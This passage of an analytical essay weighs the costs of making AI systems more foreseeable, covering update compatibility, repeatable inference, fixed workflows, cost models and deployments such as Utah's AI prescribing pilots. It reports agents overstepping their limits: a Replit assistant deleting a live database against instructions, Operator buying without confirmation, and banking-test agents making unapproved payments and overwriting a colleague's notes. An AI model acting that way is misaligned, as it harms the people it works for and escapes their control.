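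The gap between what predictors and users can foresee also affects who should answer for a mistake. If liability depends on whether any diligent method could have predicted the harm, as Zhou and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a better predictor makes more errors legally foreseeable without helping users foresee them. This strengthens the case for holding the deployer responsible, since the deployer can test the system and run the predictor, while a chatbot user usually can do neither.

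## How can a system be built to be more predictable, and what does that cost?

An assessor forecasts a system's errors without changing the system. Developers can also change the system to make its errors easier to foresee, as Damani and colleagues did by rewarding calibrated confidence. Other changes aim to make a system dependable on easy tasks, keep it working the same way after an update, make its output repeatable, or leave fewer decisions to the model. Researchers have measured only some of the drawbacks of these changes.

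### Penalising errors on easy tasks

Training normally counts an error on an easy question the same as an error on a hard one. In their *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues proposed counting errors on easy questions more heavily, so that users could rely on a model for tasks that people find simple.

Suppose half of all questions are easy, and a developer can train either of these versions:

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
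|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Version B | 99% | 35% | 67% |

Training favours version A if all errors count equally, and version B if an error on an easy question counts for more than about 1.7 errors on hard ones. Version B's accuracy is three percentage points lower, but a user who needs 99% accuracy can use it for every easy question, while version A isn't accurate enough for them on either easy or hard questions. For a forecaster who knows only whether a question is easy, the expected Brier score improves from 0.17 with version A to about 0.12 with version B.

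These figures are invented, and published tests of the proposal are hard to find. Related work suggests the proposal may be harder to carry out than the example implies. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models on word puzzles with spelling constraints. People found "loll" 83% of the time, while models missed it 98% of the time. Models also missed "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although they clearly know both words. The penalty is meant to remove errors like these, but if they come from the way a model processes spelling, a heavier penalty may use up training effort without removing them.

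Developers would also need to know which tasks are easy. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which AI systems marked schoolchildren's short answers, found that models did not reliably do badly on the questions that human markers disagreed about. This is only indirect evidence, because disagreement between markers isn't quite the same as difficulty. Developers could instead measure difficulty by the model's own success rate, but that wouldn't make the system more predictable to users, who don't know which tasks the model does well.

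The penalty might also slow a model's progress. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites a study in which the hardest training examples produced the largest gains and easy ones produced very little. It also cites work in which training on easy data did almost as well as training on hard data, even on hard test questions. Both results concern average performance, so neither settles the matter. A model could improve very little on average and still stop making the few errors on easy questions that mislead its users.

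### Keeping updates compatible with what users have learned

In their 2019 work on updates, Bansal and colleagues measure how many of the old version's successes a new version keeps:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose a program sorts 100 emails a day. The old version gets 80 right and always fails on the 20 with attachments. The staff have learned this and sort those 20 themselves, so they never act on an error. An update then gets 90 right: 18 of the emails with attachments and 72 of the others. Its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%, because it still gets right 72 of the 80 emails that the old version did. Until the staff change their habits, they act on eight errors a day and gain nothing from the improvement on emails with attachments, because they still sort those by hand.

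To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors that the old version didn't make:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

Suppose the developer could instead release an update that fixes only eight of the old errors and breaks one case, so it gets 87 right. Counting each error as 1, the first update has a loss of 10 + 8λ and the second a loss of 13 + λ. Training therefore leads to the second update if λ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. That update sorts three fewer emails correctly than the first, but the staff act on one error a day instead of eight.

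If the first update's eight new errors follow a pattern, the staff can learn it and may then do better with that more accurate version than with the compatible one. The compatibility score also counts every old success, including those nobody had learned to expect. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors updates to individual users and reports a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on average, although the gains varied widely between users.

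In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues go further and train a model for the way a person will use it. The person either accepts the model's recommendation or does the task alone. In their main test, accepting a right answer scores 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 1. A person who does the task alone is always right but scores only 0.5, because of the effort. Accepting is therefore better than working alone only if the model is at least 75% confident. Below that, its accuracy doesn't help the team, so the researchers trained models to maximise the team's expected score instead of accuracy.

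On an artificial data set designed to illustrate the idea, retraining lowered a simple model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised a simulated team's score from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real data sets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the team's score fell for both types of model tested. On two of the four it fell to 0.50, the score a person gets by doing every case alone, apparently because the retrained models' predictions had become too uncertain for anyone to use. On one of those two data sets, the team had scored 0.575 with the more accurate model.

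The method failed partly because its training target depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right. An exhaustive search for better models on simplified versions of the real data found a gain of at most 0.007. Giving up accuracy can improve the team's result in principle, but this work gives little reason to expect a large improvement in practice.

### New language models that break old successes

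Businesses often write a prompt for one version of a language model and keep it when the next version arrives. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested what happens when only the model changes. The models graded from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human grades. The table shows the results for one fixed prompt on two sets of queries.

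| Update | Right before | Right after | Right before but wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 56% and 60% | 36% and 39% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58% and 59% | 43% and 49% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% and 24% | 36% and 41% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 47% and 59% | 54% and 62% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45% and 52% | 47% and 51% | 2.3% |

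Even the updates that clearly raised accuracy caused errors on some cases that had been correct before. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points, which is more than a loss of that size could cause. The 28.0% must be a share of all cases, so GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

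GPT-5 Mini had not become much worse at judging relevance, though. The correlation between its grades and people's fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on one set of queries and from 0.55 to 0.54 on the other. It ranked passages almost as well as before but used the grading scale differently. A new prompt might fix this, but someone relying on the old prompt would first have to notice the problem.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found the same pattern in general-knowledge questions, mathematics and code. Five updates to small models raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but each introduced errors in cases the older model had got right. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

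They then looked for a warning sign of such failures. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence predicted them well among questions the old model had got right, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. Across all questions, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.63, because low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a deployer, who usually doesn't know which questions the old model would have got right.

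Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. One of three examples showed a clear gain of 1.8 points, or three programming problems out of 164, and the researchers had chosen the warning signs after seeing the results. The method also requires keeping two models running.

Developers can do more, because they control the training. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adds a small set of extra parameters to the new model. During training, the adapted model learns to match the new version on tokens it predicts correctly and the old version on the rest. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut the number of broken cases by up to 40% while keeping the overall improvement. Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that when both versions are wrong, the new one should preferably repeat the old mistake, because users may have learned to work around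 it. *FlipGuard* (2024) tries to limit broken cases when a model is trained on human preferences.

### Staying with an old version

A deployer can avoid updates by asking the provider for a fixed version of a model, but will also miss the improvements. In Yu and colleagues' test, staying with Llama 3 would have avoided the 6.7% of cases that Llama 3.1 broke but missed the 21.8% that it fixed.

Keeping a model version fixed may also be harder than it sounds. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that customers could hold fixed. Some model names refer to whichever version is current. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to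 check that the model they were using was the one described in the company's safety tests.

A model's behaviour may change even if its parameters don't. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model under a name that Anthropic says always refers to the same version. Between two rounds of tests, one component of the model's yes-no bias halved while a related one didn't change. The paper attributes the change to the software that runs the model, which customers can't hold fixed. It recommends recording the date of each test as well as the model's name.

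### Making output repeatable

Even at a temperature of zero, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, because rounding makes its results depend on the order in which numbers are added. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that parallel processing is not the main reason a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Many engineers had blamed it, on the theory that whichever part of a chip finishes first adds its result first. The lab repeated one multiplication of large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got an identical result every time.

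The order of additions changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches of varying size. At quiet times, when a batch is small, the software may split each sum into parts to use more of the chip, which changes the order.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

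The fix slows the server, which can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In the lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar approach. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs repeatable output can also slow down the others in its batch, because the whole batch must then use the slower method. In one test, this cut the number of tokens per second by 56%.

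The slowdown from making output repeatable is shrinking. *CoRun* (2026) makes output repeatable by controlling the size of the computations, and it processes 15% to 324% more in the same time than the method that fixes the order for every batch size. That comparison is with the slower method, not with ordinary software, so it doesn't show that output can be made repeatable without slowing the system.

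Repeatability can also improve training. In one of the lab's reinforcement learning experiments, tiny numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that learned from them made the model's reward collapse. Making their numerical results match exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

Repeatable output mainly helps people who test and audit a system, because they can reproduce a reported failure and check whether a repair worked. If output is repeatable and a test passes on Monday but fails on Tuesday, something in the system must have changed. Without repeatability, such a result is hard to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that a hidden change to the service may be the cause, but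 ordinary randomness could also explain it.

But making a model's output repeatable does not make it correct. If a model is right on 80% of questions, repeatable output means that it will always be right or always be wrong on a question worded the same way. A user with a new question still has an 80% chance of a right answer and no better idea of which answers to doubt. Changing the wording, even to fix a typo, creates a new request that may get a different answer. The user also can no longer ask the same question again and take varying answers as a sign that the model may be wrong.

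### Leaving fewer decisions to the model

A developer can restrict the form of a model's output through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a required format. Most providers offer this for JSON, a common data format. An opinion piece republished by O'Reilly points out that the same technique could make a model produce only legal chess moves. Other software can then rely on the form of the output but not its content, since a legal move can still lose the game.

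Format errors cause some failures, but fixing them may remove only a small share of the total. In the small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Yu and colleagues used a Gemini model to classify why newer versions of Gemini Flash got previously correct grades wrong. With the single prompt, it attributed 4.6% of the cases to formatting and many more to the newer version giving too much weight to one detail of the passage.

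The O'Reilly piece notes that forcing a model to write JSON may make its answers worse, but gives no figures. It mainly criticises providers for withholding controls that developers already have with downloadable models. Anthropic, for example, stopped letting developers write the opening words of a response when it launched its Claude 4.6 models. The technology doesn't require such limits, though providers have reasons for them, including the risk that attackers will misuse the controls.

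Developers can also use conventional code for steps that follow fixed rules. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Models usually follow instructions in a prompt, but not always. If the database had been set to refuse delete commands from the assistant, the command would have failed whatever the model decided. Such a block would also stop the assistant from deleting data when it should.

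A fixed workflow extends this idea to a whole task. Conventional code sets the order of the steps and calls the model only for some of them, while a free agent chooses each step itself. Suppose handling a refund takes five steps: understanding the request, finding the order, checking the deadline, calculating the amount and writing a reply. If a free agent gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about 90% of refunds correctly (0.98⁵). If code handles the three middle steps without error, this rises to about 96% (0.98²), and any mistake must be in the first or last step.

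Some requests won't fit the workflow, such as one that combines two orders. If these make up 8% of the total and go to a person, the workflow completes slightly fewer refunds correctly than the free agent (88% of the total versus 90%) but makes far fewer mistakes (just under 4% versus almost 10%).

Bagal and colleagues made their summaries of customer comments far more stable by using fixed categories, but such categories can hide a complaint that nobody anticipated.

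Yu and colleagues compared their single prompt with a more rigid procedure, in which the model rates how well a passage answers each question on a fixed list. These ratings then determine the grade. The procedure did not make updates consistently safer:

- In the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, it reduced the share of broken cases from 28.0% to 11.5%.
- In the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, it raised the share from 4.8% to 11.5%.
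- In the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy fell from 48% to 15% on one set of queries, compared with a fall from 58% to 43% with the single prompt.

The Qwen result contradicts Yu and colleagues' suggestion that explicit rules reduce the effect of a severe disruption. The procedure's grades also usually correlated less well with human grades than the single prompt's did. The quality of the questions may partly explain this, because the oldest model in each family wrote them.

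The model still made a judgement at every step of this procedure, so the comparison is weak evidence about workflows that replace some of those judgements with code. But in 18.3% of the cases that newer Gemini versions broke under the procedure, the model's reasoning was sound and its score contradicted it. Yu and colleagues blame the step that combines the ratings. If they are right, a few lines of ordinary code could do that step without error.

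### Which costs are unavoidable?

Some loss of performance follows from the mathematics. If a developer could find the version of a model with the fewest errors, adding a second requirement, such as compatibility or success on easy tasks, could not reduce errors further, and would increase them unless that version already met the requirement. Similarly, software that can choose the fastest method for each batch can't be slower than software restricted to methods that give repeatable output. The size of this loss in speed depends on engineering, and it has already shrunk.

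But this argument concerns the best possible system, and real models fall short of it. *MUSCLE* reduced the number of broken cases and kept the overall improvement, and Damani and colleagues' calibration reward barely reduced their small model's accuracy. These results suggest that part of today's unpredictability comes from what developers train and select models for. A developer who looks only at average accuracy will see the email program's first update as a gain of ten points and won't notice the eight broken cases. Measuring those cases would take little effort. The tradeoff in removing errors on easy tasks is harder to classify, because it depends on whether those errors come from training priorities or from limits in what the models can do.

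A fixed workflow gives up more capability as models improve. If the refund agent became right on 99.9% of steps, it would complete 99.5% of refunds correctly on its own. The workflow would still send 8% of requests to a person, even though the agent could handle nearly all of them.

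## When should a deployer choose the weaker but more foreseeable system?

A deployer choosing between a strong system and a weaker, more foreseeable one has to compare the cost of the mistakes the weaker system would prevent with the extra cost of using it. For example, a refund workflow that sends 8% of requests to people is worth having only if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the extra staff time.

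### Working out the choice from costs

Suppose a company has 1,000 cases to process and can use either of two systems that cost the same to run. (The figures are invented.) The strong system makes 50 errors, and nobody can tell in advance which cases it will get wrong. The weak system makes 120 errors, but 115 of them fall in 150 cases that the company can pick out beforehand and give to its staff. Assume for now that the staff get every case right.

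Let *L* be the cost of an error that nobody catches and *h* the cost of having a person handle one case. Then:

cost of the strong system = 50*L*

cost of the weak system = 5*L* + 150*h*

The weak system is cheaper once *L*, the cost of an uncaught error, is more than about 3.3 times *h*, the cost of having a person handle a case. If *h* is $10, that threshold is about $33. If *L* is above 170*h*, or $1,700, the company would do better to use neither system and pay its staff 1,000*h* to handle everything.

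This comparison favors the weak system, because only the weak system comes with a way to flag risky cases. Suppose the company trains a predictor for the strong system that flags 100 cases, and these contain 40 of the system's 50 errors. The strong system then costs 10*L* + 100*h*, and the weak system is cheaper only if *L* is more than 10*h*.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
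| Below 2.5*h* | Strong system, no flags |
| 2.5*h* to 10*h* | Strong system with the predictor |
| 10*h* to 170*h* | Weak system with its flags |
| Above 170*h* | People handle everything |

The calculation depends on how many flagged cases people have to take and how many errors remain afterward, not on the total number of errors. Compared with the strong system and its predictor, the weak system leaves five fewer errors but requires people to handle 50 more cases, so the threshold is 50/5 = 10.

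That makes the result fragile. If the weak system's flags caught 110 errors instead of 115, it would leave ten uncaught, the same as the strong system with its predictor. Staff would still have to handle 50 more cases, so the weak system could never be cheaper. A company would also need a large test to notice the difference. In a test of 1,000 cases, a system that leaves ten errors on average would leave seven or fewer about a fifth of the time.

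Staff make mistakes too. If they get 2% of cases wrong, the weak system leaves eight errors and the strong one with its predictor leaves 12, which raises the threshold from 10*h* to 12.5*h*. Having staff handle everything would leave 20 errors, so it would cost more than the weak system however damaging errors were. The advice to give the most dangerous work entirely to staff therefore assumes that they are extremely accurate, which in this example means getting less than about 0.6% of cases wrong.

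### When someone can check the answers

The company could also have the strong system handle every case and have someone check the results. If a check costs a tenth as much as handling the case by hand, checking all 1,000 results costs 100*h* and redoing the 50 wrong ones costs another 50*h*. No errors remain, so the total is 150*h*, which is 5*L* less than the weak system's 5*L* + 150*h*.

But if the checker misses a fifth of the errors, ten remain and the cost is 10*L* + 140*h*, which is worse than using the predictor. Participants in the *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues often missed more than a fifth.

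In *Are better models better?* (2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes tasks where checking a model's answer takes as much work as finding it yourself. He asked GPT-4o how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982, but the model gave him wrong numbers, even after he supplied the census document and explained where to look. He objected less to the error than to having to look up the number himself to detect it. A better model might be more likely to be right, but that didn't help him because he still couldn't tell whether a given answer was correct.

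Evans contrasts this with software development and marketing, where people can usually see or test for mistakes, which he thinks is why generative AI caught on there first. He concluded that he couldn't use a language model at all for tasks with a definite answer that the user can't easily check.

That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. When the harm from an error is smaller than the effort of avoiding it, an answer that is probably right can still be useful. But Evans limits his claim to answers that can be wrong "in important ways", which implies a high *L*. He also allows that models might one day be right 99.99% of the time, and that the problem might not matter then. His example is nearly two years old, and current models may well find the number, but his distinction between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't doesn't depend on how good the models are.

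In the same article, Evans reports that Anthropic's Claude declined to answer the question because it would probably make something up. He counts this as a strength. In the cost model, an abstention like this flags a likely error at no cost.

### How much autonomy does the system have?

The researchers who favour foreseeability are mostly concerned with serious errors that go uncaught. José Hernández-Orallo's group makes its narrower claim about high-stakes applications, where *L* is large compared with *h*. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the agent study with Rabanser, emphasise how independently a system acts.

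Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for systems with more autonomy. A programmer can review a coding assistant's suggestion before it takes effect, so a bad suggestion is only an annoyance. They think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite being imperfect. But a refund that an AI customer service agent issues by itself is final.

One of their examples is an agent that approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two, although the request and policy are the same. Customers in identical positions would get different decisions, which could damage the company's reputation and expose it to legal claims. Another is an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. Even if both runs succeed, the company can't plan its budget.

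They also describe real failures of autonomy. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot advised businesses to do illegal things. Both systems had seemed capable in internal assessments.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require an agent to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves from a closed trial to real use. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

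A fixed limit differs from the cost model, under which a rare catastrophe is acceptable if the savings are large enough. Such a limit makes sense when nobody can estimate *L* with any confidence, or when the people harmed aren't the ones who save money. But it can be too strict, since it doesn't account for the harm done by delaying a useful system. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an organisation could treat good reliability scores as sufficient and deploy a system too early.

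### The case for the most capable model

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) argue that deployers who automate meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available. They assign dollar costs to mistakes, delays and abstentions, and combine these into one figure for each model. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. Even when a mistake cost only ten cents, a single large model often beat a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and sends the questions it seems unable to answer to a more powerful one.

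The invented company shows why the thresholds can be so low. Without any flags, the strong system makes 70 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the weak one. If it cost five cents more per case, the company would pay an extra $50 to avoid those errors. That is worthwhile if each error costs more than about 71 cents, as most business errors do.

This is a good argument against choosing a weaker model to save on computing, but it is less relevant to choosing one because its errors are easier to foresee. Zellinger and Thomson's method can handle that choice, since it includes the price of abstaining. Their advice that the strongest model is "typically" the best choice also leaves room for exceptions, which might include a weak system that flags its likely errors well.

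*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) calculates the expected cost of getting one correct solution, so a model that charges one cent per attempt and succeeds half the time costs two cents. By this measure, small models were the cheapest for basic arithmetic problems, large models for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems. The measure leaves out the damage that wrong solutions do, so it best suits tasks where someone can recognise and discard them.

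Another argument for capability is that the weak system can leave more people without help. The cost model assumes that staff are available for every flagged case. Suppose they have time for only 100. With the weak system, 50 of the 150 flagged cases then go unhandled, each with a cost *w* in lost business or harm to the customer. The weak system still leaves five fewer errors than the strong one with its predictor, so its total cost is lower only if the cost of an error is more than ten times *w*. That might be true if an unhandled case is a bank transfer that can wait until Monday, but it might not be if it is a patient who would otherwise see no doctor at all.

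### Putting checks around a strong model

Deployers can also keep the strongest model and restrict what it can do. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, shows where this would help. Several tasks required the agent to get approval before making a payment. Among attempts that carried out the financial action, Gemini broke the approval rule in 17 of 64, Sol in 13 of 63, Opus in 11 of 61 and Grok in none of 67.

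On one equipment financing task, Opus paid suppliers the full amount owed instead of the approved instalments in five of eight attempts, overpaying by $21,320 each time. A bank could respond by choosing Grok, whatever its results on other tasks. Or it could program its payment system to refuse any transfer without a matching approval, which would have stopped all five payments, and then use whichever model does the rest of the work best.

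Such limits work only for errors that someone has thought of. On the same task, each of the four models overwrote a colleague's review note and lost part of its contents in at least seven of its eight attempts. A rule about payments wouldn't have prevented that, although an error this regular is easy to predict once someone has seen it.

A more thorough approach is to move most of the work into ordinary code. Pandey and Mody (2026), in *AI in Manufacturing*, created records for a fictional carmaker, with 44,318 lines of purchase orders and 46 engineering drawings, and asked eight leading models to find overpriced parts. The fair price for similar plastic parts was €0.498 plus €4.070 per kilogram, so a two-kilogram part should cost about €8.64. Two parts were priced well above this formula. The company bought one of them at the same inflated price for two plants, so comparing prices between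 plants wouldn't reveal the problem.

When the researchers gave the models everything in one prompt, only eight of 24 runs found both parts, and only one model did so reliably. Some runs included invented weights, and one overstated the savings by 380%. The researchers then built a pipeline in which code did every calculation and the models only sorted files and read the drawings. Seven of the eight models found both parts, raised no false alarms and gave the same answer every time. The cheapest of the seven cost about one seven-hundredth as much as the only reliable single-prompt result.

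Pandey founded the company that sells this design. The researchers based the pipeline's requirements on the failures they saw with the single prompt and then tested the pipeline on the same data, so it may do worse on another company's records. But the result does weaken the case for always buying the strongest model, because it mattered little which model read the drawings once code did the calculations.

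### An invoice test in which the most capable set-up came last

*Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (Teo, 2026) reports a test that seems to favour weaker models outright. Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a system of agents that investigates errors in supplier invoices and hands a person any invoice it can't resolve. The research was a master's project, which MIT's student profile *Rui Yang Teo* describes as work on accounts payable at a large healthcare company. The researchers ran several combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

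| Configuration | Resolved without human help | Invoices not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 91% | 4 |
| Budget | 95% | 2 |
| Mid-tier | 100% | 0 |

(The counts in the last column follow from the percentages.)

The premium configuration used the strongest reasoning model available. All the failures came from identifying duplicate invoices, which required weighing five competing rules. Teo thinks the model spent too long reasoning and gave hedged answers on borderline cases that a more constrained model flagged.

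Four invoices are very little evidence. If each of the four had been equally likely to go wrong in either configuration, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four going wrong in the premium one. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and doesn't present the results as a final ranking.

The test is also weak evidence about foreseeability. Every failure involved duplicates, so a company that knew this could send checks for duplicates to a person or to ordinary code and still use the premium model for everything else. The cost of the failures is also unclear, because Teo's article doesn't distinguish between hedging that led the system to pass four invoices to a person, which would cost 4*h*, and paying four invoices twice, which would cost 4*L*.

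Its more useful lesson may be about testing whole systems. When the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read documents, the system used about 68% more computation per invoice because the agent first had to clean up messier text. Adding a supervisor that could send work back for another attempt made the system slower but no more accurate. Teo notes that a second attempt might matter more on ambiguous invoices, which the test didn't include.

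CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* describes an older experiment with a similar result. Researchers asked three models how much stock a shop should order before it knows the demand. GPT-4, which they considered the most sophisticated, often calculated the best quantity and then changed it to manage risk, even when there was no risk. GPT-4o stuck to simple formulas and ordered more steadily. These models are now far behind the best, but Chen Zhi, one of the researchers, says newer ones still show biases, though not always for the same reasons.

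Both tests suggest that a deployer should try several models on the actual job. They don't show that a deployer should give up accuracy for predictability, because the weaker model did better in both.

### Utah's AI prescriber

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to patients who haven't seen a doctor. The system treats only mild to moderate acne, prescribes only topical treatments, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It can choose only from a short list of treatments ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", *Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026).

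These limits address both parts of the cost model. The rule to refer severe cases is a flag that anyone can understand in advance. Restricting the system to creams and gels lowers *L*, because a wrong cream or gel is less likely to do serious harm than a wrong pill. The limits may exclude patients the system could treat, but nobody has to predict its errors on riskier treatments.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of how supervision will loosen:

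- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

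The review is strict at first, but it can't rule out rare harm. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case in the first 100 patients, and an 8% chance of seeing none in 500. The 95% target is also an average, so it wouldn't show whether the disagreements all involved patients with the same skin condition. Reviewing each case could reveal this pattern if someone looked for it, and the company could then refer patients with that condition to a doctor.

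Sunil quotes Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, as saying that AI will matter most when it helps people get care "they otherwise would not receive". This is a reason to count the patients a cautious system turns away, as well as the errors it avoids. Wenus has a commercial interest in the argument, though, and the pilot will not show how many patients would have gone untreated unless someone collects that information.

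Utah has set a higher bar for a pilot of prescription renewals by the company Legion. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The system must pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. A stricter standard makes sense where a mistake could do more damage. Companies can propose their own benchmarks, but the state must approve and publish them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

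Limiting an AI system to a narrow task doesn't settle every objection. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes an earlier pilot in which an AI system handles only routine renewals that follow guidelines. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

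One of the board's concerns was that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A system that followed the renewal guidelines perfectly would be easy to predict, and its success rate would look excellent. It could still contribute to this harm, because its narrow task does not include checking whether the patient should be taking something else.

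### Companies that moved from free agents to rules

At the end of 2025, the software company Salesforce became a well-known example of a business that gave its agents less freedom. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, reported that the company's view of its agent product, Agentforce, had changed. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* describes the change as a move towards simple, rule-based automation. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, who blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. The company had also found that agents lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions.

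Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Salesforce says it is an oversimplification to claim it has lost confidence in language models. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) attributes the product's greater reliance on rules to customers, who had stopped asking what AI could do next and started asking whether they could depend on it. The lost-confidence account and Salesforce's own agree that the product now relies more on rules, but differ on whether this corrects a mistake or is a normal stage in developing a product.

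Some steps are better left to rules. Cygnus Alpha reports second-hand that the home security company Vivint told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation. Sometimes the agent didn't, and there was no error message to alert anyone. A line of code could send the survey every time, with no loss of capability.

In accounting, companies have another reason to prefer rules. Levi (2026), in *How C3 AI's Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls*, explains that her company may have to defend an invoice decision to an auditor years later. A model that reads the same invoice twice, reaches two different answers and leaves no record of why would be unacceptable. Levi's company, C3 AI, sells the system she describes, so her account is weak evidence that the system works well. But she identifies a problem that accuracy figures don't measure, which is that even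 a correct payment can cause trouble if nobody can show how the company decided to make it.

These cases show what some companies chose, but none compares costs before and after the change, so we can't tell whether the companies benefited. The cases also differ from the choice in the cost model, because the companies kept using language models but gave them fewer decisions. Limiting a model's decisions may be a more common way to make a system more foreseeable than switching to a weaker model.

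### Who pays for the errors?

The cost model assumes that the deployer bears the full cost of an error, but often someone else bears part of it. Suppose an uncaught error costs 20*h* in total, which makes the weak system the best choice overall. If the deployer pays only a tenth of that and customers bear the rest, an error costs the deployer 2*h*. The strong system with no flags is then the cheapest option for the deployer, although it leaves 50 uncaught errors instead of five.

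Liability rules can correct this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI system's outputs. The contract lasts 12 months and permits only the services in Nolla's proposal, so the company needs written approval to extend the system to other medicines. Injured patients can still seek remedies under any law that the contract doesn't waive.

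The European Union's AI Act (2024) instead regulates the system before anyone comes to harm. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

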